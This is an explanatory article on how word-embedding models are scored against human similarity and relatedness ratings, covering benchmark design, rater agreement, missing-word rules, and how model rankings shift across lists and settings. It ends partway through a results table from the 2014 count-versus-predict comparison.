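# Comparing word-embedding models across many word-similarity and relatedness benchmarks: what aggregate tables can and cannot show

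## How word vectors are scored against human ratings

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers, usually from a large body of text, based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. If *coast* and *shore* often appear near the same words, they end up with similar vectors. Other software can then use the vectors for tasks such as tagging parts of speech or classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

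There are many ways to learn word vectors, and people who build or use them want to know which ones are good. They can test each set of vectors in a working language system, but that takes effort, and Bakarov (2018) warns in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* that success on one such task does not carry over to another. The popular shortcut is the word-pair benchmark, a list of word pairs that people have rated for closeness of meaning. The average rating for a pair is its gold rating. A model scores well if the pairs that people rated as closer in meaning also have vectors that are closer together. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, say the test is appealing because it is fast and needs little computation. A typical paper reports the scores of several models on several lists in a table and identifies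 the best-scoring model.

### From two vectors to one score

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors **a** and **b** is their cosine:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

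Training updates frequent words more often, which makes their vectors longer. The cosine removes this advantage by dividing by length, but words of similar frequency still tend to lie closer together than their meanings warrant, as Faruqui and colleagues explain.

Next, one sorts the pairs by cosine, sorts them again by gold rating, and measures how well the two orders agree. The standard measure is Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho):

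ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, and d is the difference between a pair's rank in the human ordering and its rank in the model's. ρ is 1 when the two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula assumes there are no ties. When pairs tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

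Faruqui and colleagues print five word pairs from WordSim-353, a widely used list with ratings from 0 to 10. The gold ratings below come from their paper, and the cosines are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Pair | Gold rating | Human place | Invented cosine | Model place | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money – cash | 9.15 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| love – sex | 6.77 | 2 | 0.34 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
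| lad – brother | 4.46 | 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| development – issue | 3.97 | 4 | 0.38 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| stock – jaguar | 0.92 | 5 | 0.07 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

ρ depends only on the order of the word pairs, so raising the cosine of *money* and *cash* from 0.61 to 0.99 would leave ρ at 0.70. The size of the gaps between human ratings doesn't affect it either. If the model otherwise matched the human order, swapping *lad – brother* with *development – issue*, which people rated half a point apart, would lower ρ exactly as much as swapping *money – cash* with *love – sex*, which they rated more than two points apart.

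One misplaced pair can lower the score much more on a short list than on a long one. If a model ranks the pairs exactly as humans do, except that it puts the top pair last, Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6/(n + 1), where n is the number of pairs. This error lowers ρ by 0.19 on a list of 30 pairs, 0.09 on 65, 0.017 on 353 and 0.002 on 3,000.

Human raters do not agree perfectly with one another, so a correlation of 1 is not a realistic target for a model. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) gives two measures of human agreement on WordSim-353. The ratings of any two raters correlate at 0.61 on average, while one rater's ratings correlate with the average of all the others at 0.76. A model from 2012 scored 0.71, between the two. The second measure is the fairer comparison, since the model is also scored against an average of many raters. Human agreement also varies between lists. *SimVerb-3500*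 (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) reports that two raters' ratings correlate at 0.84 on average on its 3,500 verb pairs, while the best model trained only on text reached 0.36.

### From 65 slips of paper to wordvectors.org

Researchers compared words' contexts with human ratings of meaning before word embeddings existed. In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough collected such ratings to test whether words that are closer in meaning share more of the words around them. *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures* (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013) describes how each participant received 65 slips of paper with a pair of nouns on each, read them all, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then gave every pair a score from 0.0 to 4.0. The results supported the hypothesis, but Rubenstein and Goodenough concluded that shared context is a reliable sign only for pairs that are very similar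 in meaning. Later users of the list seldom mention this reservation.

The ratings were first used to test the distributional hypothesis. Later researchers largely accepted the hypothesis and used the ratings to evaluate models built on it.

The ratings have proved stable. Miller and Charles collected new ones for 30 of the 65 pairs in 1991, and these correlated with the originals at 0.97. Szumlanski and colleagues report that two later replications correlated with Miller and Charles's ratings at 0.96 and 0.95. These correlations somewhat overstate how reliable the method is, because Miller and Charles chose ten pairs each of high, medium and low similarity, and people seldom disagree about whether *gem* and *jewel* are closer than *noon* and *string*.

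Faruqui and Dyer (2014), in *Community Evaluation and Exchange of Word Vectors at wordvectors.org*, presented a website that gathered ten of these lists. Researchers could upload a file of vectors, have the site score it on every list by cosine and Spearman's ρ, and see it placed on a leaderboard, which made it easier to produce tables covering many benchmarks. The site also offered several published sets of vectors for comparison. Two years later, Faruqui and Dyer co-wrote *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, which took its list of benchmarks from the site and concluded that such tests can lead to incorrect inferences.

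### The main benchmarks

Most entries in the table come from the catalogues by Faruqui and Dyer and by Bakarov. Those for SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 come from the papers that introduced them. A dash means that neither catalogue gives a word class.

| Benchmark | Year | Pairs | Word classes | Relation rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 1965 | 65 | nouns | similarity |
| MC-30 | 1991 | 30 | nouns | similarity |
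| WordSim-353 | 2002 | 353 | mixed, with some proper names | relatedness, under ambiguous instructions |
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | 2009 | 203 | as WordSim-353 | same ratings; similar and unrelated pairs only |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | 2009 | 252 | as WordSim-353 | same ratings; related but dissimilar pairs, and unrelated ones |
| YP-130 | 2006 | 130 | verbs | similarity |
| MTurk-287 | 2011 | 287 | – | relatedness |
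| MTurk-771 | 2012 | 771 | – | relatedness |
| MEN | 2012 | 3,000 | mixed, mostly concrete | relatedness |
| SCWS | 2012 | 2,003 | mixed | similarity, with each word shown in a passage of text |
| Rare Words | 2013 | 2,034 | mostly nouns | similarity |
| SimLex-999 | 2014 | 999 | 666 noun, 222 verb and 111 adjective pairs | similarity |
| SimVerb-3500 | 2016 | 3,500 | verbs | similarity |

Similarity means likeness in kind, while relatedness means any strong connection in meaning or use. Ratings depend on which one people are asked to judge. *Journey* and *car* scored 1.16 out of 4 when Miller and Charles asked about similarity, and 3.00 when Szumlanski and colleagues asked about relatedness.

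The lists also differ in how many human ratings each score is based on. According to Gabrilovich (2002), in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, 13 people rated the first 153 pairs of WordSim-353 and 16 people rated the other 200. SimLex-999 used 500 paid raters, with at least 36 rating each pair. SimVerb-3500 had 843 raters and at least ten ratings per pair. For MEN, a single rater compared each pair with 50 others, and the pair's score out of 50 is the number of times it was chosen as the more related one. The difference in scales does not affect ρ, which depends only on the order of the scores. Using different raters does not necessarily change the scores much either. Gerz and colleagues found that the SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 ratings correlate at 0.91 on the 170 verb pairs the two lists share.

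The lists overlap, so adding up results from ten columns of a table does not combine ten independent tests. MC-30 is a part of RG-65 with fresh ratings, and WordSim-353 contains all 30 of those pairs, rated again. The two subsets of WordSim-353 have 455 entries in total, so at least 102 pairs must appear in both. These are the unrelated pairs, which Hill and colleagues note belong to each subset. An unrelated pair such as *noon* and *string* therefore appears in five of the ten lists on wordvectors.org, while a pair in MTurk-771 usually appears in one.

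### When a model has no vector for a word

A model has vectors only for the words in its vocabulary, and benchmarks contain words outside it. Rare Words is especially likely to contain such words because its makers deliberately chose infrequent ones. *Better Word Representations with Recursive Neural Networks for Morphology* (Luong, Socher and Manning, 2013) introduced the benchmark. The paper is about a weakness of earlier models, which treated morphologically related words as unrelated.

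When a model has no vector for a word in a pair, an evaluator can skip the pair, give it a cosine of zero, or use a substitute vector. The substitute may be crude, such as the average of all the model's vectors, or the model may be designed to produce one. The method in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016) represents a word as a sum of vectors for smaller units, so a word missing from the training text can still get a vector from its parts.

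The five pairs from WordSim-353 show how much the rule can matter. The invented model scored 0.70 when it had vectors for all the words. Suppose instead that it lacks either *jaguar* or *cash*, and that the substitute vector gives the affected pair a cosine of 0.36.

| Rule for the missing word | ρ without *jaguar* | ρ without *cash* |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the pair | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score the pair zero | 0.70 | −0.30 |
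| Use the substitute vector | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Scoring the pair zero does no harm when the missing word is *jaguar*, because *stock* and *jaguar* belong at the bottom of the ranking anyway. When the missing word is *cash*, it lowers the model's score sharply. A list of only five pairs exaggerates the effect, but on a long list a zero still raises the score if the pair is unrelated and lowers it if the pair is closely related.

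Skipping pairs that a model's vocabulary doesn't cover biases the comparison, because each model is scored on its own set of pairs, and a model with a small vocabulary is scored only on common words. The oldest case, from 1995, predates word embeddings. Resnik was using WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings, which did not cover two of Miller and Charles's 30 pairs. The remaining 28 became a separate benchmark, MC-28.

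Scores from papers that used different rules are therefore not comparable, even when the model files and the word list are identical. The safe course is to score every model on only the pairs they all cover and to report how many pairs remain.

### Turning a row of scores into a ranking

Once every model has a score on every list, most authors want a single overall verdict. Faruqui and colleagues describe how researchers have chosen a model's settings by taking either those with the best average score across all the lists or those that beat a baseline on most of them. Researchers use much the same methods to compare models, and four of these matter here.

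- The average is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of benchmarks.
- The win count is the number of benchmarks on which a model has the highest score.
- The mean rank is a model's average position when the models are ordered separately on each benchmark.
- The pair-weighted mean is an average in which each benchmark counts in proportion to its number of word pairs.

The ordinary average and the pair-weighted mean may rank different models first because they weight the lists very differently. Across the ten lists on wordvectors.org, MC-30 has a tenth of the weight in the ordinary average but less than half a per cent in the pair-weighted mean, where MEN and Rare Words together have 71 per cent.

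## WordSim-353 and SimLex-999: similarity against relatedness

WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 often appear side by side in the same table, and many authors describe both as tests of word similarity. Some pairs have almost the same rating on both lists. *Coast* and *shore*, for example, are rated 9.10 out of 10 on WordSim-353 and 9.00 on SimLex-999. Other ratings differ widely. *Clothes* and *closet* are rated 8.00 on WordSim-353 but 1.96 on SimLex-999, so placing the two words close together helps a model on WordSim-353 and hurts it on SimLex-999.

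Hill and colleagues give the example of a car, which is similar to a bike but only related to petrol. They call the link between *car* and *petrol* "association" and measure it with a database of free associations, for which people saw a word and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. The strength of an association is the share of people who saw the first word and wrote the second. For example, about 42 per cent of the people who saw *refrigerator* wrote *food*.

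Similarity and association overlap a good deal. Across the roughly 72,000 pairs in the database, association strength correlates at 0.65 with closeness in WordNet. A model that had learned only association would therefore seem to capture similarity fairly well on most pairs. The difference shows only on pairs such as *refrigerator* and *food*, which are strongly associated but not at all alike. Over a tenth of the pairs in the database score below 0.25 for WordNet closeness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

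### Two sets of instructions

Raters for WordSim-353 gave each word pair a "similarity score" from 0 to 10, but the ends of the scale were labelled "totally unrelated" and "VERY closely related", and raters were told to treat antonyms as similar. Hill and colleagues call these instructions ambiguous, while Gabrilovich, who maintains the list, describes the task as estimating relatedness. The ratings fit his description, since some pairs of merely related things score higher than pairs of similar things. A slide in *Introductory Remarks* (2019), from the RepEval workshop on evaluating word vectors, lists *computer* and *keyboard* at 7.62, *book* and *paper* at 7.46, *tiger* and *cat* at 7.35, and *plane* and *car* at 5.77. *Maradona* and *football* have 8.62.

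Hill and colleagues explained similarity to the SimLex-999 raters through synonyms rather than a formal definition, contrasted it with association, and then tested whether the raters had understood. One test question asked raters to pick the similar pair from *bread* and *butter*, *bread* and *toast*, and *stale* and *bread*. Under these instructions, antonyms received the lowest average similarity rating of the nine WordNet relations compared, 1.72 out of 10, although they had the strongest free associations.

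### Splitting WordSim-353

*A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2009) tried to separate the two relations within WordSim-353. Ideally, the paper explains, there would have been two versions of the list, each with its own precise instructions. Agirre and colleagues instead sorted the existing pairs. Three annotators judged how the words in each pair were connected, and their labels produced two overlapping subsets. The subsets share 103 pairs, all of them unrelated, according to R Documentation's *WordSim353*, a help page for a copy of the list in the R statistics language. *SimRelUz* (2022), an Uzbek benchmark, later did something close to the two-version ideal by having eleven raters give every pair one score for similarity and another for relatedness.

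Agirre and colleagues then scored several methods on the whole list and on each subset. Their two main text-based methods used 1.6 trillion words from the web. The bag-of-words method counts every word that appears near the target, in any order. The ordered-window method treats the whole stretch of surrounding words as a single context, so two words get similar vectors only if they occur in the same contexts, as *car* and *automobile* do in "repair or replace the … if it is stolen". The other two methods in the table use WordNet instead of text, one with the links in its definitions and one without.

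| Method | Whole list | Similarity subset | Relatedness subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Ordered windows | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| WordNet 3.0 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| WordNet 3.0 with definitions | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Bag of words leads ordered windows by five points on the full list. It trails by seven points on the similarity subset and leads by sixteen on the relatedness subset. Someone who saw only the full-list score would pick the wrong method for finding synonyms.

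Hill and colleagues object that even the similarity subset does not test similarity. Its ratings come from people who were judging relatedness, and Agirre and colleagues moved the associated but dissimilar pairs, which could expose a model that confuses association with similarity, into the relatedness subset. The remaining pairs are either similar with high ratings or unrelated with low ones, so a model that captures only association can tell them apart. Unrelated pairs make up about half of the subset (103 of 203).

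Hill and colleagues had 100 people rate WordSim-353 under the SimLex-999 instructions, to test the effect of changing the instructions but not the pairs. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlate with the old at 0.76 on the whole list, 0.73 on the similarity subset and 0.38 on the relatedness subset. One sentence in their paper says ratings fell more on the similarity subset, but the correlations and their conclusion point to the relatedness subset. A model that matched the new similarity ratings perfectly would therefore score only 0.76 on WordSim-353, and 0.38 on its relatedness subset.

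### Building SimLex-999

Hill and colleagues took 900 of their 999 pairs from the free-association database, so the words in these pairs are all associated to some degree. These pairs include synonyms, members of the same category, antonyms, and words that are only associated. For the other 99 pairs, they shuffled the words at random and kept combinations that nobody in the database had associated.

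To keep noun, verb and adjective pairs separate, SimLex-999 excludes any word used as its main part of speech less than 75 per cent of the time in a large British corpus. Within each part of speech, it balances concrete and abstract words.

SimLex-999 raters scored word pairs with sliders from 0 to 6, and Hill and colleagues later rescaled the scores to 0 to 10. Each screen showed six or seven pairs so that raters would compare them with one another, and the last pair on one screen reappeared as the first on the next. Each person rated 119 pairs, including 20 that everybody rated. Hill and colleagues used those 20 to identify raters who were generally generous or strict, and shifted the ratings of 32 such people by one point.

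This sampling explains much of the list's difficulty for models. Only a tenth of the pairs are unrelated, compared with 29 per cent in WordSim-353, so telling related words from unrelated ones adds little to a model's score. Most of the score depends on how the model ranks the related pairs.

### What human agreement says about a ceiling

The average correlation between two raters is 0.67 on SimLex-999 and 0.61 on WordSim-353. The correlation between one rater and the average of the others is 0.78 on SimLex-999 and 0.76 on WordSim-353. Researchers commonly treat this kind of agreement as the upper limit for a model's score, and Hill and colleagues therefore argue that models have little room left to improve on WordSim-353 but plenty on SimLex-999.

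Neither figure is a true upper limit. Suppose that each rating is a judgement that all raters share plus an error of the rater's own, and that the errors are independent and equally large. If two raters correlate at *r*, a single rater correlates with the shared judgement at √*r*. The average of *k* raters correlates with it at

√( *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) )

because the errors partly cancel. For WordSim-353, with *r* = 0.61 and 13 raters, the first figure is 0.78 and the second is 0.98. Multiplying them gives the expected correlation between one rater and the average, 0.76, which is what Hill and colleagues found. A model that captured the shared judgement exactly would score about 0.98. The formula is for Pearson correlations and only approximates Spearman's ρ, and real raters share some of their errors, but the gap between 0.76 and 0.98 is too wide for that to matter much. Human agreement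 measures how well a typical person does. A model that passes it has beaten one rater at predicting the group's average.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) now also reports a score of 0.771 on SimLex-999 for vectors drawn from large language models, about as good as a typical human rater.

The agreement figures for the two lists are also less comparable than they look. Hill and colleagues excluded 99 of their 500 raters, many for agreeing too little with the rest. They report agreement of 0.67 among "all respondents", which may or may not include those 99. If it does not, the exclusions themselves raised the figure. Agreement on SimLex-999 was 0.79 for adjectives, 0.72 for verbs and 0.61 for nouns. WordSim-353 consists mostly of nouns and its figure is also 0.61, so the clearer instructions for SimLex-999 did not produce closer agreement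 on nouns.

Raters disagree widely on some WordSim-353 pairs. In *A critique of word similarity* (Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues, 2016), 13 people's ratings of *tiger* and *cat* range from 0.5 to 0.9, after rescaling to a maximum of 1. Across the list, about one in ten ratings is more than two points out of ten from its pair's average.

### Models that change places

Hill and colleagues scored three sets of published or newly trained vectors on both lists and on MEN, the 3,000-pair relatedness benchmark. Collobert and Weston's 2008 model is trained to distinguish a real sentence from one with a wrong last word. Huang and colleagues' 2012 model has the same task but also uses the whole document as context. Word2vec, from 2013, learns by predicting a word's neighbours. The last column covers the third of SimLex-999 with the strongest free associations.

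| Model | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 | 333 most associated SimLex pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang (2012) | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.098 | −0.037 |
| Collobert and Weston (2008) | 0.494 | 0.575 | 0.268 | 0.070 |
| Word2vec (2013) | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.414 | 0.260 |

Word2vec scores highest in every column. Of the other two models, the Huang model leads by 13 points on WordSim-353 but trails by 17 on SimLex-999. It also trails by 27 points on MEN, which is a relatedness benchmark like WordSim-353, so the reversal is hard to explain by saying that document-wide context taught the model relatedness at the expense of similarity. Hill and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. The contrast between similarity and relatedness therefore cannot account for every reversal between two lists.

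All three models do worse on the most associated pairs, as expected if association misleads them. Ratings in that subset still range from 0.23 (*shrink* and *grow*) to 9.80 (*vanish* and *disappear*), so a narrow range of ratings does not explain the drop.

### Narrow windows, wide windows and syntax

A context window is the number of words on each side of a word that count as its neighbours during training. The words right next to a noun are mostly those that fit its grammatical role and the kind of thing it names. For example, *coffee* and *tea* both appear next to *drink* and *hot*. Words that share these close neighbours can usually replace one another. Neighbours ten words away reflect the topic of the passage, and *coffee* shares those with *cup* and *café*. Narrow windows should therefore favour similarity, and wide windows should favour relatedness.

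The cleanest numbers come from Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, who trained word2vec models on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, identical except for window sizes of one and five. They trained each model on plain text and again on text with a part-of-speech tag on every word, so that the verb *run* and the noun *run* get separate vectors. The scores below are for 100-dimensional vectors, averaged over three training runs.

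| Benchmark | Plain text, window 1 | Plain text, window 5 | Tagged text, window 1 | Tagged text, window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 nouns | 0.427 | 0.393 | 0.423 | 0.391 |
| SimLex-999 verbs | 0.221 | 0.140 | 0.235 | 0.146 |
| SimLex-999 adjectives | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.514 | 0.443 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| MEN | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.726 |

On plain text, the narrow window scores three to eight points higher than the wide one on every part of SimLex-999, while the wide window scores three points higher on WordSim-353 and one point higher on MEN. Xue and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but all of them are in the expected direction.

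Other experiments gave less consistent results. Hill and colleagues found that cutting the window from ten to two barely improved word2vec's score on SimLex-999, and a count-based model did slightly better with the wider window. *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models* (Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues, 2019) covers the widest range of windows, using every size from 1 to 15 with both of word2vec's training methods. Skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word, and CBOW predicts the word from its neighbours. The table gives the percentage change in score when the window grows from 2 to 15, so a 20 per cent fall from 0.40 would give 0.32.

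| Benchmark | Skip-gram | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | −20% | −1% |
| SimVerb-3500 | −30% | +6% |
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | −6% | +13% |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | +4% | +42% |
| WordSim-353, whole list | −3% | +24% |
| MEN | −2% | +9% |

With both skip-gram and CBOW, wider windows help the relatedness subset more than the similarity subset. The size of the effect of widening the window, and often its sign, depends on the training method, so the advice to use a narrow window for similarity is sound for skip-gram but nearly irrelevant for CBOW on SimLex-999.

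Hershcovich and colleagues also tested part of the usual explanation. If narrow windows capture which words can replace one another, a word's nearest neighbours in the vector space should belong to its own word class more often than they do with wide windows, and this is what they found. For skip-gram, 66 per cent of an adjective's nearest neighbours are adjectives at window 1 and 39 per cent at window 15. The same pattern holds for nouns and verbs, and for CBOW. But this does not explain the benchmark scores. Related pairs in WordSim-353 and MEN share a word class more often than unrelated pairs do, which should favour narrow windows, yet CBOW improves on both as the window widens. In SimLex-999 the two words always share a class by design, so a preference for the same class cannot help, yet skip-gram does best there with narrow windows. Hershcovich and colleagues do not resolve the contradiction.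 Word class may be too coarse a measure. For example, *coffee* and *cup* are both nouns, but only *coffee* can follow *drink*.

A model can also choose a word's neighbours by syntax. A parser works out which words depend grammatically on which, and the model learns from those links, however far apart the words are. Hill and colleagues compared word2vec with a version trained on such links from the same text. The score on SimLex-999 rose from 0.414 to 0.446, and on the 333 most associated pairs from 0.260 to 0.347. The larger gain on the most associated pairs supports the idea that syntactic contexts help a model tell similarity from association. Results from Agirre and colleagues also support it. Their syntactic vectors score 0.81 or 0.82 on RG-65, a similarity list, where bag-of-words vectors score between 0.75 and 0.81. On WordSim-353 the syntactic vectors score at most 0.62, below the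 0.64 or 0.65 of the bag-of-words vectors.

*The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors built from 14 kinds of grammatical link and found consistently higher correlations on the similarity subset of WordSim-353 than on the relatedness subset. This adds less evidence for an effect of syntax than it seems to, because the methods in Agirre and colleagues' table all score higher on the similarity subset too, including bag of words, which ignores syntax. To credit the syntax, one would need to show that the gap is wider for these vectors than for vectors built from ordinary context windows.

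### Nouns, verbs and adjectives

The table from Xue and colleagues also shows that a single SimLex-999 score hides differences between parts of speech. With a window of one on plain text, the same vectors score 0.455 on adjectives, 0.427 on nouns and 0.221 on verbs. Hill and colleagues found the same order with word2vec, with scores of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.27. Human raters agree with one another more on verbs than on nouns, so the low verb scores are due to the models rather than the ratings.

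A change that improves scores for one word class may do nothing for another. Part-of-speech tags raise the adjective score by five or six points and the verb score by about one, but don't change the noun score. Tagging slightly lowers the scores on WordSim-353 and MEN, where Xue and colleagues had no word class to use and so averaged each word's vectors. In Hill and colleagues' comparison, syntactic contexts add eleven points for verbs, nine for nouns and two for adjectives.

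Xue and colleagues then tested which neighbouring words improve verb vectors. They trained vectors on text containing only verbs, then on the same text with the adverbs put back. With a window of one, the score on SimLex-999 verbs rose from 0.182 to 0.282. Putting back the same number of random words instead gave 0.172, so the gain comes from the adverbs, not from having more text. Adding adjectives to noun-only text gave a noun score less than a point higher than adding random words did. The researchers caution against reading too much into this contrast between verbs and nouns. A line of verb-only text has about five words and a line of noun-only text thirteen, so the same number of added words changes a verb's context more.

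Because two-thirds of SimLex-999 consists of noun pairs, a model can improve a lot on verbs or adjectives while its overall score barely changes. Tuning a model on nouns can also hurt its performance on verbs. *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* (2017) greatly improved an earlier model's score on SimLex-999 verbs, mainly because the earlier version had been tuned on noun benchmarks.

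### Whether a low SimLex score is a fault

A developer whose vectors do well on WordSim-353 and badly on SimLex-999 may reasonably reply that the vectors were meant to capture relatedness. Hill and colleagues grant that such models may be better suited to sorting texts by topic or working out which sense of a word a passage uses. Similarity matters more for building thesauri and for machine translation. Batchkarov and colleagues go further and argue that how similar two words are always depends on the application. "Good acting" and "cluttered set" are opposites to someone sorting theatre reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but nearly equivalent to someone searching the news for stories about theatre. On their view, it is unsurprising that *chicken* and *rice* score 0.14 on SimLex-999 and 0.68 on MEN, with both scales running from 0 to 1.

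The objection also applies in reverse. The model in *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* is designed to capture similarity. It beats word2vec on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 and, as intended, scores very low on the relatedness subset of WordSim-353.

Hill and colleagues mainly argue that judging similarity takes rich, structured knowledge of concepts, so a similarity test is a good stand-in when the vectors' eventual use is unknown. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that vectors with higher SimLex-999 scores work better in applications. Their more modest point, that a benchmark should make clear which relation it measures, is harder to dispute, since a model scores lower on WordSim-353 for rating coffee and cup as dissimilar.

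Another reply is that a low score may underrate the vectors. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, argue that word vectors hold more information than the cosine reveals. They apply a linear transformation that changes which words count as close, and can tune the same vectors towards similarity or relatedness without any outside data. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, language-model vectors compared by cosine score 0.705 on SimLex-999 and 0.668 on MTurk-771, a relatedness benchmark. The scores rise to 0.771 and 0.755 when the vectors are compared by the rank order of their entries. If the cosine does miss information in the vectors, a low SimLex-999 score reflects both the vectors and the cosine, and does not prove that the vectors lack information about similarity.

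The objection does hold against calling the lower-scoring model worse without saying what it is worse at. It is also a reason not to average a model's scores on the two lists, since the average favors a compromise that may suit neither someone building a thesaurus nor someone classifying texts by topic.

### Comparisons in place of ratings

Clearer instructions do not fix every problem with rating scales. Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation*, point out that SimLex-999 raters knew to score dissimilar pairs low but had to decide for themselves how low. *Smart* and *dumb* scored about 0.6 and *winter* and *summer* 2.38, and a model's result depends partly on whether it reproduces that arbitrary order. They also see little sense in asking whether *cat* and *pet* are more similar than *winter* and *season*. Spearman's ρ also gives a ranking on which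 raters were almost evenly split the same weight as one on which they nearly all agreed.

Their remedy is to build the test around target words and a single chosen relation. For the target *singer* and the relation between a thing and its category, people rank only the words that stand in that relation, such as *musician*, *performer*, *artist* and *person*. Words with some other connection, such as *song*, and unrelated words, such as *laptop*, automatically rank below these. Each resulting comparison has weight |2*R* − 1|, where *R* is the share of people who preferred the first word to the second. A model's score is the total weight of the comparisons it gets right, divided by the total weight of all comparisons.

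The five comparisons that Avraham and Goldberg give for *singer* show the effect. Their weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.6. The comparison of *musician* with *performer*, on which people split 60 to 40, has the weight of 0.2. A model that gets only this comparison wrong scores 3.4/3.6, or 0.94, while a model whose only error is ranking *song* above *musician* scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72.

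Avraham and Goldberg built two such datasets of Hebrew nouns, one for categories and one for fellow members of a category. Agreement between raters was 0.646 and 0.659, against 0.612 for the nouns in SimLex-999. The improvement is modest and the languages differ, but the Hebrew raters had no unrelated pairs, which are easy to agree on. The breakdown by type of comparison is more useful. In the category dataset, a word2vec model ranked the right word above an unrelated one in 86 per cent of cases, but above a word related in the wrong way in only 62.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Dataset makers have to choose the relation in advance, so a model's rank can still change from one dataset to the other.

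Ten years later, *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) also replaced ratings with choices. Li and colleagues took the vocabulary of SimLex-999 without its scores and paired the words at random. Their 115 participants each saw 25 sets of two pairs, made of words, pictures or both, and chose the pair that seemed more similar. A model's score is the share of participants' choices it matches. The twelve models tested agreed only partly with people. Models trained on text alone matched people's choices more often overall than those trained on text and images.

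A forced choice is easy for untrained people and spares them from deciding how low to rate a pair. It does not address Avraham and Goldberg's objection to comparing pairs with no word in common, and random pairing makes the problem worse because most randomly paired words have little to do with each other. Participants also had to decide for themselves whether coffee and a cup count as similar, the same ambiguity that Hill and colleagues found in the instructions for WordSim-353.

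## Count-based against prediction-based models: the 2014 comparison and its 2015 retest

People rated different relations for WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, so the two lists understandably rank models differently. But the ranking on a single list can also change when the models' settings change. The best-documented case is a dispute from 2014 and 2015 over whether models that predict words learn better vectors than models that count them.

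A count-based model starts from a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Each cell holds the number of times the two words appeared near each other. Raw counts make poor vectors because words like *the* and *of* appear near everything, so the model replaces each count with a measure of how far it exceeds the count expected by chance. It may then compress the rows, which can have 300,000 entries, to a few hundred. A prediction-based model such as word2vec gives every word a random vector, then gradually adjusts the vectors as it processes the text to better predict which words appear together, without building the table.

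### The 2014 comparison

In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) knew of only three earlier works, all limited in scope, that directly compared count-based and prediction-based models. As long-time users of count-based models, they admit they had hoped the excitement about prediction was hype, but their results persuaded them otherwise.

The 2014 comparison used models trained on the same 2.8 billion words from the web, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. The 36 count-based models cover two window sizes, two measures of association, and vectors either left at full length or compressed by one of two methods to 200, 300, 400 or 500 dimensions. The 48 prediction-based models all use CBOW, the word2vec method that predicts a word from its neighbours. They differ in window size, vector length, training procedure, and whether some occurrences of very frequent words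 were discarded.

The results fill fourteen columns. Five are word-pair benchmarks, one is a multiple-choice synonym test, three test sorting nouns into categories, and two test judging how typical a noun is as the subject or object of a verb. The last three are analogies, such as finding the word that relates to *grandson* as *sister* does to *brother*. The fourteen columns use only ten separate sets of test items, because WordSim-353 appears both whole and as two subsets, and the analogies appear both whole and in two parts.

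These are the word-pair columns. RG-65 uses Pearson's correlation, the others Spearman's, and MEN stands for a 1,000-pair test portion of that list.

| Model | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | Similarity subset | Relatedness subset | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based, best setting for each list | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Prediction-based, best setting for each list | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
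| Count-based, best single setting | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
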